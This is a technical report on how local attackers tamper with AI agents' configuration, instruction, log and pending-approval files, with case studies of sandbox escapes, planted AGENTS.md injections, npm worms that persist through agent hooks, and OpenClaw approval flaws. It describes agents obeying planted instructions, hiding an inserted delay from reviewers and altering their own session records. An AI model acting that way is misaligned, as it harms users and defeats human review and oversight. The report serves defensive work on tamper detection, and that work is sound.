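# Local tampering with an AI agent's files, and the difference between tamper evidence and tamper resistance

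## The files an agent runs on, who can write to them, and two kinds of protection

An AI agent is a language model that a surrounding program, called the harness, runs in a loop. When the model's output asks for a tool, such as a shell command or a file edit, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The harness also stores the agent's runtime files, typically as plain text and small databases in the user's home directory. These files consist of configuration, instructions, saved state, logs and pending actions, which are tool calls the harness has saved while they wait for approval or execution.

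A local attacker is any person or process able to write to those files on the machine where the agent runs. Such an attacker can edit the configuration to change what the agent may do, or edit the log to change what an investigator will later believe it did, without having to trick the model. Defences against these edits are of two kinds, which people often confuse. Tamper resistance prevents a change or makes it difficult, while tamper evidence lets someone who checks find out that a change was made.

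### What OpenClaw keeps on disk

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users host themselves. It takes requests over messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp and carries them out with shell commands, a browser and the local file system. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied what traces it leaves in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*. They first read the source code to see where the program might store data. Then they installed version 2026.2.2-3 on a virtual machine running Debian 13 Linux, set it up and had various exchanges with the agent, capturing a disk image at each step. They compared consecutive images to see which files each action had created, deleted, renamed or modified, then checked the contents of those files against what they had entered.

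Nearly all the files were in `.openclaw`, a hidden directory in the user's home directory. The paths below are relative to `.openclaw`, except those of the runtime logs.

| Kind of file | Location | Contents | Steers or records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | `openclaw.json` | Agent, model, channel and permission settings | Steers |
| Credentials | `credentials/`, `agents/{id}/agent/auth-profiles.json` | Logins for messaging channels; API keys and access tokens for model providers | Steers |
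| Session transcripts | `agents/{id}/sessions/*.jsonl` | Full history of conversation and tool calls | Records, and can steer |
| Scheduled jobs | `cron/jobs.json`, `cron/runs/` | Tasks the agent starts on a timer; their run history | Job list steers, run history records |
| Runtime logs | `/tmp/openclaw/*.log` | Runtime events, usually one file per day | Records |

The agent's workspace also contains Markdown instruction files. `SOUL.md` holds personality traits and safety boundaries, and `HEARTBEAT.md` lists tasks for the agent to perform periodically. OpenClaw injects the curated memory file, `MEMORY.md`, into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. A sentence that an attacker adds there looks to the model like the owner's own. However, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that such files only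 guide the model and that later context can override them. By contrast, the harness itself applies the permission settings in `openclaw.json`.

The last column of the table sorts the files by what an edit achieves. Editing a steering file affects what the agent does next, while editing a recording file affects what people can find out about what it did before. A transcript can be both. In the loop that Pirch and colleagues describe, the harness answers each new event by building a prompt from the session's state and chat history. If it rebuilds that history from the stored transcript, altering the transcript falsifies the record and also changes the agent's next move.

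When the agent in the study edits a file with its own tools, the transcript records the operation and its payload, so an investigator can often recover earlier versions of a memory file. Edits made outside those tools, such as changing the agent's instructions by opening `SOUL.md` in an ordinary text editor, don't appear in the transcript.

Gruber and Hilgert note that a tool call present in the runtime logs but missing from the transcript can suggest that someone tampered with the transcript. This check is useful only while the logs exist. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours whenever its logger starts or its logger settings change, and the retention period is hard-coded. An investigator who arrives after a weekend may therefore have no logs to compare with the transcript. An attacker who can write to the transcript can usually write to the log as well.

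The study covers one version of a fast-changing program on one operating system, so the exact paths will soon be out of date, though the kinds of file should change more slowly. The study also leaves out main memory and network traffic.

### Who can write to the files

What a protection is worth depends on where the attacker stands, and it helps to fix four levels.

The lowest is a process confined to a project folder, such as a shell command that the harness runs in a container. It can write to any file in that folder and can read only the keys left there. The harm it can do depends on which runtime files are in the folder. OpenClaw's default workspace contains the instruction files and the agent's memory, so a process confined to it could rewrite the agent's instructions but could not reach `openclaw.json`, which is one directory up.

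A process running as the same user as the harness can rewrite every file in the table, because ordinary file permissions attach to user accounts and do not distinguish the harness from other programs that user starts. It can also read the provider keys, the Telegram bot token (stored in `openclaw.json`) and any signing key that the harness loads from an ordinary file. Access rules inside the harness offer limited help. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and found that all four enforce file access control at the same privilege level at which they process input. Code that takes control of input processing therefore has the same privileges as the access control meant to contain it.

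An administrator or root process can write to any file on the machine, change ownership and permissions, and replace the harness or the checking program. It can also read keys from files and, with more effort, from the memory of running programs. Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues (2020) describe the usual route to this position in *CUSTOS*, a design for tamper-evident operating-system logs. An intruder arrives without privileges, establishes a foothold, gains full control of the system and only then cleans up the logs. They cite reports that 72% of incident response specialists have come across tampered logs in an investigation. They think it may be impossible to fully prevent tampering by such an attacker, so the aim should be to detect it.

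A key can stay secret from root only if it is stored somewhere the operating system cannot read. CUSTOS keeps its signing key in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor prevents even privileged software from accessing. A hardware security module, a separate device that holds keys and computes with them, serves the same purpose. In one definition in its glossary entry *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the device as providing "tamper-evident and intrusion-resistant" safeguarding. With either arrangement, new log entries can still be false, because a root process can send false events to the component that signs them. Paccagnella and colleagues therefore aim for a guarantee that covers only log entries made before the takeover.

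The highest level is the operator, the person or organisation that runs the system. The operator has root on the machine and usually also controls the accounts that hold the backups, the off-machine copies and the keys. It can write to all of these, read any key not protected by special hardware, and reinstall the system with a different history. Most operators have no wish to attack their own agent, but their access matters once somebody else, such as a customer in a dispute, has to rely on the record. For this case, CUSTOS requires that third parties, such as agents of a court, be able to verify logs without access to secret keys. But if the operator holds the signing key and every copy of the log, a valid signature is little evidence that the operator has not altered the record. A party that the operator does not control has to hold some of the evidence.

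Local attackers mostly get in through software that the user chose to install. This can be a malicious dependency, a code library that a project or the harness pulls in, often automatically. It can also be a malicious skill. Skills are add-ons that tell an agent how to do a task, and they can include their own programs. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills, and they cite the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Unless a sandbox restricts it, code from either source runs with the rights of the account that runs the agent, so the attacker to assume by default is a process running as the same user. The agent itself can also be the attacker. *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which agents altered their own session records.

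### Tamper evidence and tamper resistance

NIST's glossary defines *tampering* as an "intentional but unauthorized" act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behavior or its data. This covers both kinds of runtime file, since changes to steering files affect the agent's behavior and changes to recording files affect its data. It doesn't cover a disk error or a clumsy edit by the owner. Comparing bytes can't distinguish either of these from an attack, so a failed check needs investigating before anyone is accused of tampering.

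Official wording for tamper evidence and tamper resistance comes mostly from hardware. In the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence*, Smith (2011) defines tamper evidence as techniques that aim to make tampering leave an irreversible physical change which a later audit can observe. His basic example is a security seal, though he adds that seals are often easy to defeat. The current US standard for devices that hold keys, FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (NIST, 2019), defines neither term and refers the reader to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. An earlier NIST draft (2009), since retired, requires devices at its second security level to have either coatings or seals that an intruder must break to reach the secrets, or pick-resistant locks. A lock makes it harder to get inside, but a skilled picker may leave no trace, whereas a broken seal shows that somebody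 has been inside.

Editing a file leaves no visible mark on it, and an attacker can reset its timestamp. Tamper evidence therefore requires comparing the file with something the attacker could not change. Tamper resistance has to come from whatever limits the attacker's access to the file.

Suppose a process running under the same user account as the agent tries to alter a configuration file. If the file is in the home directory with no copy elsewhere, it has neither tamper evidence nor tamper resistance. OpenClaw's automatic backups, `openclaw.json.bak` and its successors, don't change this, because they are in the same directory and the same process can rewrite them. If an administrator records the file's hash on a second machine, the file gains tamper evidence but no resistance. Anyone with the user's rights can still edit it, but comparing the hashes will expose the edit. If root instead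 owns the file and its directory, and the harness's account can only read them, the file has resistance without evidence. The same-user process can't change it, but if someone does get past the permissions, nothing will reveal the change. Combining root ownership with the off-machine hash gives both protections. Permissions don't stop an attacker who has root access, so only the off-machine hash still works in that case.

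The word "tamper-proof" hides these distinctions. Smith remarks that marketing departments like it, while the engineers who build the devices regard it as an aspiration. A vendor might apply it to a log that ordinary processes cannot write to, or to one that anyone can rewrite but where an auditor can detect the changes, and a buyer cannot tell which. "Integrity" is also ambiguous. NIST's glossary includes one definition of it as the property that data has not been altered without authority, and another as the prevention of unauthorised modification. A check can confirm that property after the fact, whereas prevention has to work beforehand. A testable claim specifies the file, the level of attacker, and whether the protection prevents a change or reveals it. If it reveals a change, the claim should also specify who checks and when.

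### When the check has to happen

An agent's log is mainly used later, when someone reads it to find out what happened. Detecting tampering can therefore be enough for logs, as long as the check happens before the reader draws conclusions. Detection also puts pressure on the intruder. Paccagnella and colleagues describe the intruder's position as "lose-lose" because investigators can use the logs if they are left alone, and erasing them triggers an alarm. More frequent audits trigger the alarm sooner. Detection cannot restore the lost entries, and CUSTOS treats preserving verified copies as a separate goal.

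A changed configuration file can cause harm before a later check detects the change. Suppose an attacker turns off the approval requirement for shell commands at noon, the agent deletes a directory at 12:05, and a scheduled job compares hashes at midnight. The job detects the change, but the directory is already gone. For a file that steers the agent, detection helps only if the harness checks the file before using it and stops the action when the check fails. A harness that logs a warning and continues will record the change without preventing the harm.

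If the harness verifies the file and then opens it again to read the settings, an attacker can swap the file in between. The harness can prevent this by reading the file into memory once, then checking that copy and taking the settings from it. The attacker must also be unable to change the stored hash or the program that compares it with the file's hash. Otherwise, a process running as the same user could edit both the configuration and the stored hash, and the check would pass.

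A check at startup is rarely enough, because a harness may reread its files while it runs. OpenClaw instructs the agent to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start of every session, and a scheduled job can run overnight with nobody watching. A steering file therefore needs a check each time the harness loads it. Credentials need a different kind of protection, because an attacker can copy an API key without changing the file, and comparing file contents won't detect the theft.

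Hardware designers have separate names for these two kinds of protection. In the NIST draft, the third security level adds circuitry that detects an opened cover and erases the secrets inside, whereas a seal reveals tampering only when someone inspects it. With files, the same hash comparison can provide either kind of protection. An auditor who runs it a month later gets tamper evidence, as with a seal. If a harness runs it before loading the file and refuses to continue on a mismatch, the protection is closer to what the circuit provides.

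### Hashes, MACs and digital signatures

A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from data of any length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash $H(m)$ of a file's contents $m$ is always 256 bits long, and changing one character of $m$ gives an unrelated value. For a hash function to be secure, finding two distinct inputs with the same hash must be "computationally infeasible", in the wording of the NIST draft. For SHA-256, the best known general method needs about $2^{128}$ attempts. Someone who keeps a trustworthy copy of the 32-byte hash can therefore detect any change to the file, however large it is. The copy must be trustworthy because computing a hash takes no secret, so an attacker who can replace both the file and the stored hash can make them match. Hash chains, which link log entries by hashing each one together with the previous hash, have the same weakness.

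A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. The writer computes a tag $t = \mathrm{MAC}_k(m)$ and stores it with the file. The checker, who holds the same key $k$, recomputes the tag and compares the two. HMAC, a widely used MAC, is built from an ordinary hash function. Without $k$, an attacker can edit the file but cannot produce the matching tag, so it is safe to store the tag, but not the key, next to the file. If the harness keeps $k$ in a file that its own account can read, any process running as the same user can also read it and compute a valid tag for any content. Because checking a tag requires the same key as creating one, everyone who can check a tag can also forge one. A MAC can therefore protect a file between two machines that trust each other, but it cannot settle a dispute over which of them wrote the file.

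To create a digital signature, the signer generates a private key $sk$ and a matching public key $pk$, then computes $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone with the public key can run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which returns true only if $\sigma$ is a valid signature over exactly that $m$. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) defines a signature as letting the recipient prove the origin and integrity of the data and protecting against forgery, for example by the recipient. A MAC does not protect against forgery by the recipient. Because verifying a signature requires only the public key, an outside auditor can check signed logs without holding any secret. The private key needs the same protection from a same-user process as a MAC key does. The checker's copy of the public key must be protected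 from replacement, because an attacker who replaces it can sign with their own key and pass verification. A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is current. If the owner signed a permissive configuration in March and a strict one in June, an attacker can carry out a rollback by restoring the March file and its signature, and $\mathrm{Verify}$ will still return true.

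## Protecting configuration and instruction files

A coding agent's settings fit in a short text file, usually JSON, and adding one line to that file can do as much as installing a program. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, supports hooks, which are shell commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. It reads them from `.claude/settings.json`, among other places. That file can be part of a shared repository, so anyone who can commit to the repository can define a command that will run on every collaborator's machine, as Check Point Research points out.

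Other configuration entries give an attacker control less directly. An entry for a tool server, a separate program that offers the agent extra tools, makes the harness start that program and pass its output to the model. A permission entry can let the agent run a class of commands without asking. The entry for the model provider's address determines where the harness sends every prompt, and the harness treats whatever that server returns as the model's answer. An attacker who runs the server can read the conversation, collect the login token attached to each request and choose the agent's next tool call.

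These changes remain after the malware that made them is removed. Uninstalling a malicious package deletes the package's own files, but the package manager has no record of an edit to the agent's settings, so the edit stays. In its analysis of an attack in August 2026, Microsoft warns that using Claude or the code editor VS Code can restart the malware after the original installation has ended. A hook usually points to a script that the malware stored elsewhere, so a clean-up has to remove both. A changed permission or provider address needs no script, so a virus scanner has little to recognise. Scanners can also miss files that contain a command. Google Cloud describes a malicious editor task file that the security engines on VirusTotal failed to flag for several days.

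### Planting a file without running any code

An attacker doesn't need access to the machine if planted text can get the agent to edit its own settings. Coding agents read instruction files from the folder they work in, such as `AGENTS.md` for OpenAI's Codex and `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes a malicious `AGENTS.md` found on a customer's computer, which the company Forever Security reported in October 2026. A website can save a file to Downloads without a click, and the operating system's checks on downloaded programs don't cover plain text. The file contained 13 KB of what looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, with instructions to install a malicious package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. The length helped because agents refuse a short request to install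 a package.

Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it a task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then installed the package, whatever the task was. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, ran the attacker's command.

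Claude Code was harder to fool, and the researchers wrote a different file for it. This file asked the agent to save a new provider address and presented the address as a company's internal gateway. Claude Code complied in about half of tests. With a login token captured this way, the researchers took over the account without running any code on the victim's machine. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code within the same session, because the file got Claude Code to start a helper agent that immediately connected through the attacker's server.

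These rates show that the attacks work, but they are weak estimates of how often. Forever Security sells software that monitors agents, and nobody else appears to have repeated the tests. Help Net Security's account omits the number of attempts and the model versions. If the team made 20 attempts on Claude Code and 10 succeeded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Claude Code also normally asks a person to approve a change of this kind, and the account doesn't explain how the tests handled that prompt. Readers can't use the rates to rank the two products either, because the attack on each targeted a different file and had a different aim. Still, a defender can reasonably conclude that the model's own judgement won't reliably keep a planted instruction out of the settings.

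### Code confined to the project folder

The next step up is a process that can run code, but only inside a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox uses bubblewrap, a Linux tool that restricts a process's view of the file system. Before version 2.1.2, the sandbox left the `.claude` directory writable and made particular files in it read-only. It always protected `settings.local.json`, but it protected `settings.json` only if that file already existed when Claude Code started, according to MITRE's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026), the public record of the flaw (CVE-2026-25725).

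Many projects have no `settings.json`. In those, malicious code inside the sandbox could create one containing a start-up hook. When the user next restarted Claude Code, the harness read the new file and ran the hook with host privileges, meaning outside the sandbox and with the rights of the user's account.

Version 2.1.2 protects `settings.json` even when it is absent at startup, so code in the sandbox can no longer create it. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the vulnerability record appeared on 6 February 2026, and users on automatic updates received the fix without doing anything. For machines that couldn't update, SentinelOne suggested creating an empty, read-only `settings.json` in advance. This workaround relied on the sandbox protecting any `settings.json` it found at startup. The read-only permission alone would not have been enough, because a process that can write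 to a directory can usually delete and replace a file there.

CodeAnt AI later described a related escape on macOS. It targeted the `settings.local.json` of a different project that the user already trusted, and a hook in that file ran when the user next opened the project. Protecting only the current project's files would not have stopped it.

NVIDIA's AI red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, showed that confined code can also manipulate an agent by writing an instruction file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test with a small Go program that depended on a library the team had written. A user asked Codex to change the program's greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment with internet access off, and the build ran the library there. The library checked for an environment variable that identified Codex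 and, when it found one, wrote a new `AGENTS.md`. The file contained instructions, marked as taking priority over the user's request, to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it. Codex followed these instructions and left the greeting unchanged. It also added a code comment asking any AI summariser to leave out the delay, and the summary of the proposed change didn't mention it.

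NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of a compromised dependency and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that assessment fair, because a malicious dependency can already run code.

OpenAI is right about the access the attacker needs, since a library that can write `AGENTS.md` could have written the delay directly into the program. But the agent can fit the change to whatever code it finds, and it describes the result to the reviewer as part of the user's request. How much the instruction file adds beyond that depends on how long it lasts. In a container that the harness discards after one task, the file disappears along with the library, and OpenAI's answer holds up well. On a developer's laptop, the file can remain after the developer removes the library, so a dependency that ran once can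 influence every later session. Since OpenAI planned no change, protecting the file is up to whoever runs the agent.

### Malware with the user's own rights

Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through package registries, used agent settings to persist in this way. On 19 May 2026 an attacker took over an npm account named atool and published 637 malicious versions of its packages. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* counts 317 packages, published over 22 minutes. Snyk counts 323 packages for the same 637 versions, and Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* counts 314.

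The worm ran when a developer installed one of these packages, and it stole credentials. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that it then added a start-up hook to the project's Claude Code settings and a task to the VS Code settings that runs when someone opens the folder. Both launched the credential stealer again. The worm also searched the disk for other projects with such settings and added the same entries, so one bad dependency could infect every repository on the machine.

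Tenable's *Your AI agent's config is now the payload* (2026) describes a worm that searched the home directory for the settings of many tools, including Gemini CLI, Copilot, Cursor and Codex. It added its hook next to existing ones so that they kept working. For tools that take instructions in plain text, it wrote an instruction to run its program silently and not tell the user. A related worm, Miasma, put the same command into seven kinds of configuration file. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* reports 121 affected repositories.

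A larger wave came on 4 August 2026. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions by 18:10 UTC that day, nearly all published within four hours. Microsoft and *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, by Elastic Security Labs, both report more than 400 packages. WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) cites a SafeDep count of 2,234 versions. npm had already removed 550 of these, so they were visible only in publication records, which partly explains why the version counts differ.

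Elastic Security Labs found that the August worm used stolen GitHub credentials to commit its hooks to as many as 50 branches in each repository it could reach. A developer who cloned one of these repositories could run the worm just by opening the folder, so blocking install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, doesn't close this route. VS Code asks for permission once per workspace before it runs tasks that start when a folder is opened, and it never runs them in a workspace the user hasn't marked as trusted. But many developers will have given that permission for their own repositories.

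Smaller attacks came to light in the following months. ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* reported that in September four npm packages carried the May payload, with an identical hash and the same two settings files for persistence, and that npm's new malware scanning let them through. In October researchers found npm packages carrying another worm, testmetest, which also used coding assistants to start itself. They later traced it to 42 GitHub repositories, with activity going back to July. Its main files were too large for GitHub's code search to index, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*. Searching for known malicious code failed in both cases, but comparing the settings files with a record of what they should contain doesn't depend on recognising the malware.

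### Building and checking a known-good list

The defence is to list every file that affects the agent's behaviour, record a hash of each, check the files against those hashes before the harness loads them, and refuse to start the agent if any file differs.

Most of the work is listing the files to protect. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) maps the local files of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI, so users of those tools can start there. For other harnesses, the documentation should name the main settings files. Comparing disk images, as Gruber and Hilgert did for OpenClaw, finds files that a program writes but can miss a file that it would read if somebody created one. On Linux, a system-call tracer such as `strace` can find these missing files because it shows every attempt to open a file, including attempts that fail because the file doesn't exist. Each missing path belongs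 on the list, marked "must not exist". Checking `settings.json` against such an entry would have detected the file created through CVE-2026-25725.

A list for a Claude Code user might begin like this:

| File | What a change could do | Expected state |
|---|---|---|
| `settings.json` in the user's own `.claude` directory | Add hooks or permissions in every project | Recorded hash |
| `.claude/settings.json` in each project | Run a command at session start | Absent, or recorded hash |
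| `.claude/settings.local.json` in each project | Same, for one user | Absent, or recorded hash |
| `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` anywhere in the project | Redirect the agent through its instructions | Only the recorded copies |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Run a command when the folder opens | Absent, or recorded hash |
| Every script that a hook or task runs | Change the command's effect without touching the settings | Recorded hash |
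| The harness and its editor extensions | Bypass all the settings above | Recorded hash |

The last two rows, the scripts that hooks run and the harness itself, are easy to forget. If a hook runs `check.sh`, an attacker can leave the settings alone and rewrite `check.sh`. An attacker can also tamper with the harness. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes a tampered build of the Claude Code extension that was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace that the Cursor editor uses. The build let the attacker log in to the developer's machine, and Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. The malicious code was in the extension's program file, so a check limited to settings and instructions would have missed it.

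Tenable recommends recording the hashes when a repository is first set up and checking them before any task that uses a language model. If the repository already contains a malicious hook when the hashes are recorded, later checks will not flag it. The person making the list should therefore read each file and follow every command to the script it runs before recording the hash.

The list of hashes and the program that checks it must be kept where the attacker can't change them. That means a root-owned directory if the attacker is a process running as the same user, or another machine if the attacker has root. That other machine must also do the comparison, preferably on a disk image or mounted copy, because a compromised system can report false hashes for its own files. Read-only mounts and separate accounts, covered in a later section, can prevent some of these changes.

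The comparison has to happen before anything acts on the files. For a freshly cloned repository, that means before anyone opens the folder in an editor, since an editor task can run before the agent starts. Ideally the harness checks the same bytes it is about to use. Few harnesses offer this, so in practice a small launcher checks the files and then starts the harness. This leaves a short gap in which an attacker can swap a file. The launcher also protects only sessions started through it, and malware with the user's rights can change the command search path so that typing the agent's name starts the harness directly. Having a service under another account run the check and start the agent avoids this bypass. The check should run again whenever the harness rereads its settings and before it starts a helper agent, the step through which Forever Security got code execution in the same session.

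If the launcher finds a mismatch, it should stop rather than start with default settings, because the missing or altered file may be the one that required approval for shell commands. For the same reason, it should treat a deleted file or an unreadable known-good list as a mismatch.

### Legitimate edits and false alarms

Many changes to these files are legitimate. The owner might fix a typo, or click "always allow", which can make a harness write a new permission to its settings. When a colleague updates `AGENTS.md`, the file changes for everyone who pulls the repository. Suppose 50 developers each have ten listed files, and each file changes legitimately once a month. If every change raises an alarm, that is 500 alarms a month, or about 25 every working day, and perhaps none of them is an attack. People who see that many alarms will soon accept them without looking.

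An approved-change step moves the review ahead of the alarm. Say a developer wants a hook that runs a code formatter after each edit:

1. The developer edits a copy of the settings file, leaving the live file alone.
2. A reviewer compares the copy with the current version, sees one added command and reads the script that it runs.
3. The approval tool computes the hashes of exactly the files the reviewer saw and puts them in the known-good list in place of the old ones.
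4. The tool copies the approved files into place.

The next session starts without an alarm. If malware alters the copy between steps 2 and 4, the hash won't match and the harness won't start. Replacing the old hash also prevents a rollback to an earlier, more permissive version of the file. If the list of hashes passes through places an attacker can write to, it needs a signature and a version number, which a later section covers.

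Approval must require something a process running as the user doesn't have, such as an administrator's password or a login on another machine. Otherwise malware can approve its own edit. The reviewer also has to judge a change by its content rather than the name attached to it. The August worm committed under the name "claude" with the message "chore: update config", which looks routine in a team whose agents propose config changes. WorkOS reports that another commit in the same attack had a forged bot as its author and still carried GitHub's "verified" badge. The malicious settings were also awkward to review one file at a time, because the Claude Code hook ran a script in the VS Code directory and the VS Code task ran one in the Claude directory.

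Administrators can avoid some of the alarms by setting Claude Code to accept only hooks that they manage. This blocks hooks from user and project files but doesn't protect instruction files or other settings. A checker can also hash only the dangerous parts of a file, such as hooks, tool servers, permissions and the provider address, so that a new colour theme doesn't stop work. But the checker must then read the file exactly as the harness does. If a setting appears twice and the checker takes the first value while the harness takes the second, an attacker can hide a malicious value in the second. A new release may also add a dangerous setting that the checker doesn't know about. Hashing the whole file avoids both problems, so it is the better default, with partial hashing for the few files that change every day.

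Software updates are harder to approve, because nobody can read a whole new version of the harness. Waiting a day before installing would have avoided the tampered extension, which was available for only 11 hours. But the fix for CVE-2026-25725 also arrived as an update, and the same delay would have left the sandbox vulnerable for another day. A workable rule is to delay ordinary releases but install security fixes early, once someone has compared the package with a copy from the vendor's distribution channel.

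## Protecting actions that wait for approval

When a tool call needs a person's permission, the harness has to store the call until the person answers. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a supplier 50 euros. The harness saves the payment to a file with the status "pending" and shows the user a prompt. If the user agrees, the harness changes the status to "approved" and passes the payment to the executor, which carries it out. A list of known-good hashes can't protect this file, because its contents are new each time.

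A local attacker can interfere at every step. They can edit the parameters before the prompt appears, which changes what the user sees, or afterwards, which changes what the executor does. They can also bypass the user's approval by changing the status field to "approved". If the saved call names a script, working folder or program, the attacker can change what that name refers to without editing the call. If the harness resumes the agent from a saved copy of its whole state, replacing that copy also replaces the pending action.

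Most of these attacks change something after a person or program has checked it and before the executor uses it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on this gap between check and use in agents. One of them, *Mind the Gap* (2025), proposes merging the tool that checks and the tool that acts, so that no time passes between them. That doesn't work when the check is a person's decision. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the user has 30 minutes by default to answer a prompt, so an attacker may have that long to change something.

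An attacker gains little from tampering with an approval unless the executor can do something the attacker can't. A process with the user's rights can already run shell commands as that user, so it has little reason to hijack an approved one. Code confined to the project folder gains a lot, because it can rewrite a script that the executor then runs outside the sandbox. Any attacker also gains a lot if the executor holds a bank login that the attacker can't read.

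### What OpenClaw's approvals covered

OpenClaw can pass shell commands to a node host, a connected service that runs them. OpenClaw's central process, the gateway, first matches each command to an approval. Several security advisories in 2026 described gaps in what these approvals covered.

In the simplest case, described in GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), a caller gets approval for `sh ./script.sh`, rewrites the script and then has it run. The approval covered only the text of the command, which hadn't changed, so the node host ran the rewritten script. A first fix on 7 March tied the approval to the script's contents for shell scripts and a few interpreters. A review the next day found that it missed bun and deno, two JavaScript runtimes. A fix on 9 March, released in version 2026.3.8, added them and blocks scripts that have changed since approval. It still missed other script runners,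 and OSV's *GHSA-qc36-x95h-7j53* describes the same attack through `tsx` and `jiti`. Version 2026.3.11 fixed that problem.

OpenClaw has since documented a stricter rule. It refuses an interpreter command unless it can identify exactly one local file to bind. If the developers forgot to account for a runner, OpenClaw now refuses the command instead of running it unprotected, but the rule also blocks ordinary package scripts. The documentation describes the binding as best-effort, and a snapshot of one file can't cover a second file that the script loads while running.

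The working folder had a similar problem. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25474 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), which covers GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc, reports that the approval included the folder's path only as text. When the command ran, the node host followed any symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location) in that path. An attacker who repointed the link between approval and execution could make the approved command run in a different folder, where `./build.sh` might be a different script. Version 2026.2.25 rejects a working folder that is itself a link, resolves program paths before launch, and ties approval requests from the command line to the exact arguments.

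That release still allowed links higher up the path. If `app` is an ordinary folder inside `current`, and `current` is a link, repointing `current` has the same effect. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25117 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) covers this variant. Version 2026.2.26 rejects parent links that an attacker could change. At approval time, it also saves a fixed plan containing the arguments, folder, agent and session.

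An approved program name can also resolve to a different program by the time the command runs. GCVE's *GHSA-Q399-23R3-HFX4* (2026) gives the example of `tr`, a small text utility. The approval covered only the name, which the operating system looked up in a list of folders when the command ran. Version 2026.3.1 finds the program's full path at approval, following any links, and requires the same path at execution. This check covers the program's location but not its contents, which is usually enough for a program in a root-owned folder. A program in the user's home directory also needs a hash.

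According to GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026), the display flaw was that the prompt shortened very long commands, so a user could approve a harmless beginning without seeing the rest. The executor then ran the full command exactly as OpenClaw had stored it. The advisory lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version but doesn't describe the change. A sound fix has to show the whole command or refuse any command that is too long to show.

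Two flaws came from OpenClaw's own processing of the command. In GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), the approval used text with the spaces trimmed while the node host used the original, so a program whose name ended in a space could run in place of the one on screen. GitLab's *GHSA-h3rm-6x7g-882f* (2026) describes a protective step in version 2026.3.1 that rewrote some commands after approval, so a user could approve a harmless `echo` and a local script would run instead. Any rewriting has to happen before the approval prompt appears.

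These flaws matter less to someone running OpenClaw alone on one computer. OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) describes another flaw in the series, which let a caller reuse an approval with different environment variables (the settings a program receives when it starts). It notes that most single-user setups don't rely on this kind of approval. The fix added a hash of those variables to the binding and refuses any approval that lacks that hash.

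### Whose words the user reads

A complete approval prompt can still mislead if the agent writes it. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, tested this with 15 language models as approvers, a role some deployed agents already give to a model. In one test, the user asked the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to another address. All 15 models approved the action when shown the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but refused it when shown a card that trusted code had generated from the actual call.

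Across 23 attacks, the cards raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the cards, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The results show that an approver can't catch a change that the prompt leaves out. No people took part, so the results don't show how many attacks a tired user would notice.

### Saved state in LangGraph

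LangGraph, an open-source framework for building agents, stores a pending action as part of a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's execution state. A component called a checkpointer saves one after each step, usually to a database. When a paused agent gets its answer, LangGraph loads the checkpoint and continues from there. Anyone who can change the checkpoint can therefore change what the agent does next.

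Loading a checkpoint was also dangerous in itself. LangGraph saves Python objects in a compact format called msgpack and rebuilds them when it loads the checkpoint. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by Check Point Research in June, showed that altered data could make this step run a command of the attacker's choice. This flaw, CVE-2026-28277, let an attacker with write access to stored state run code inside the application, where they might be able to get passwords and cloud credentials.

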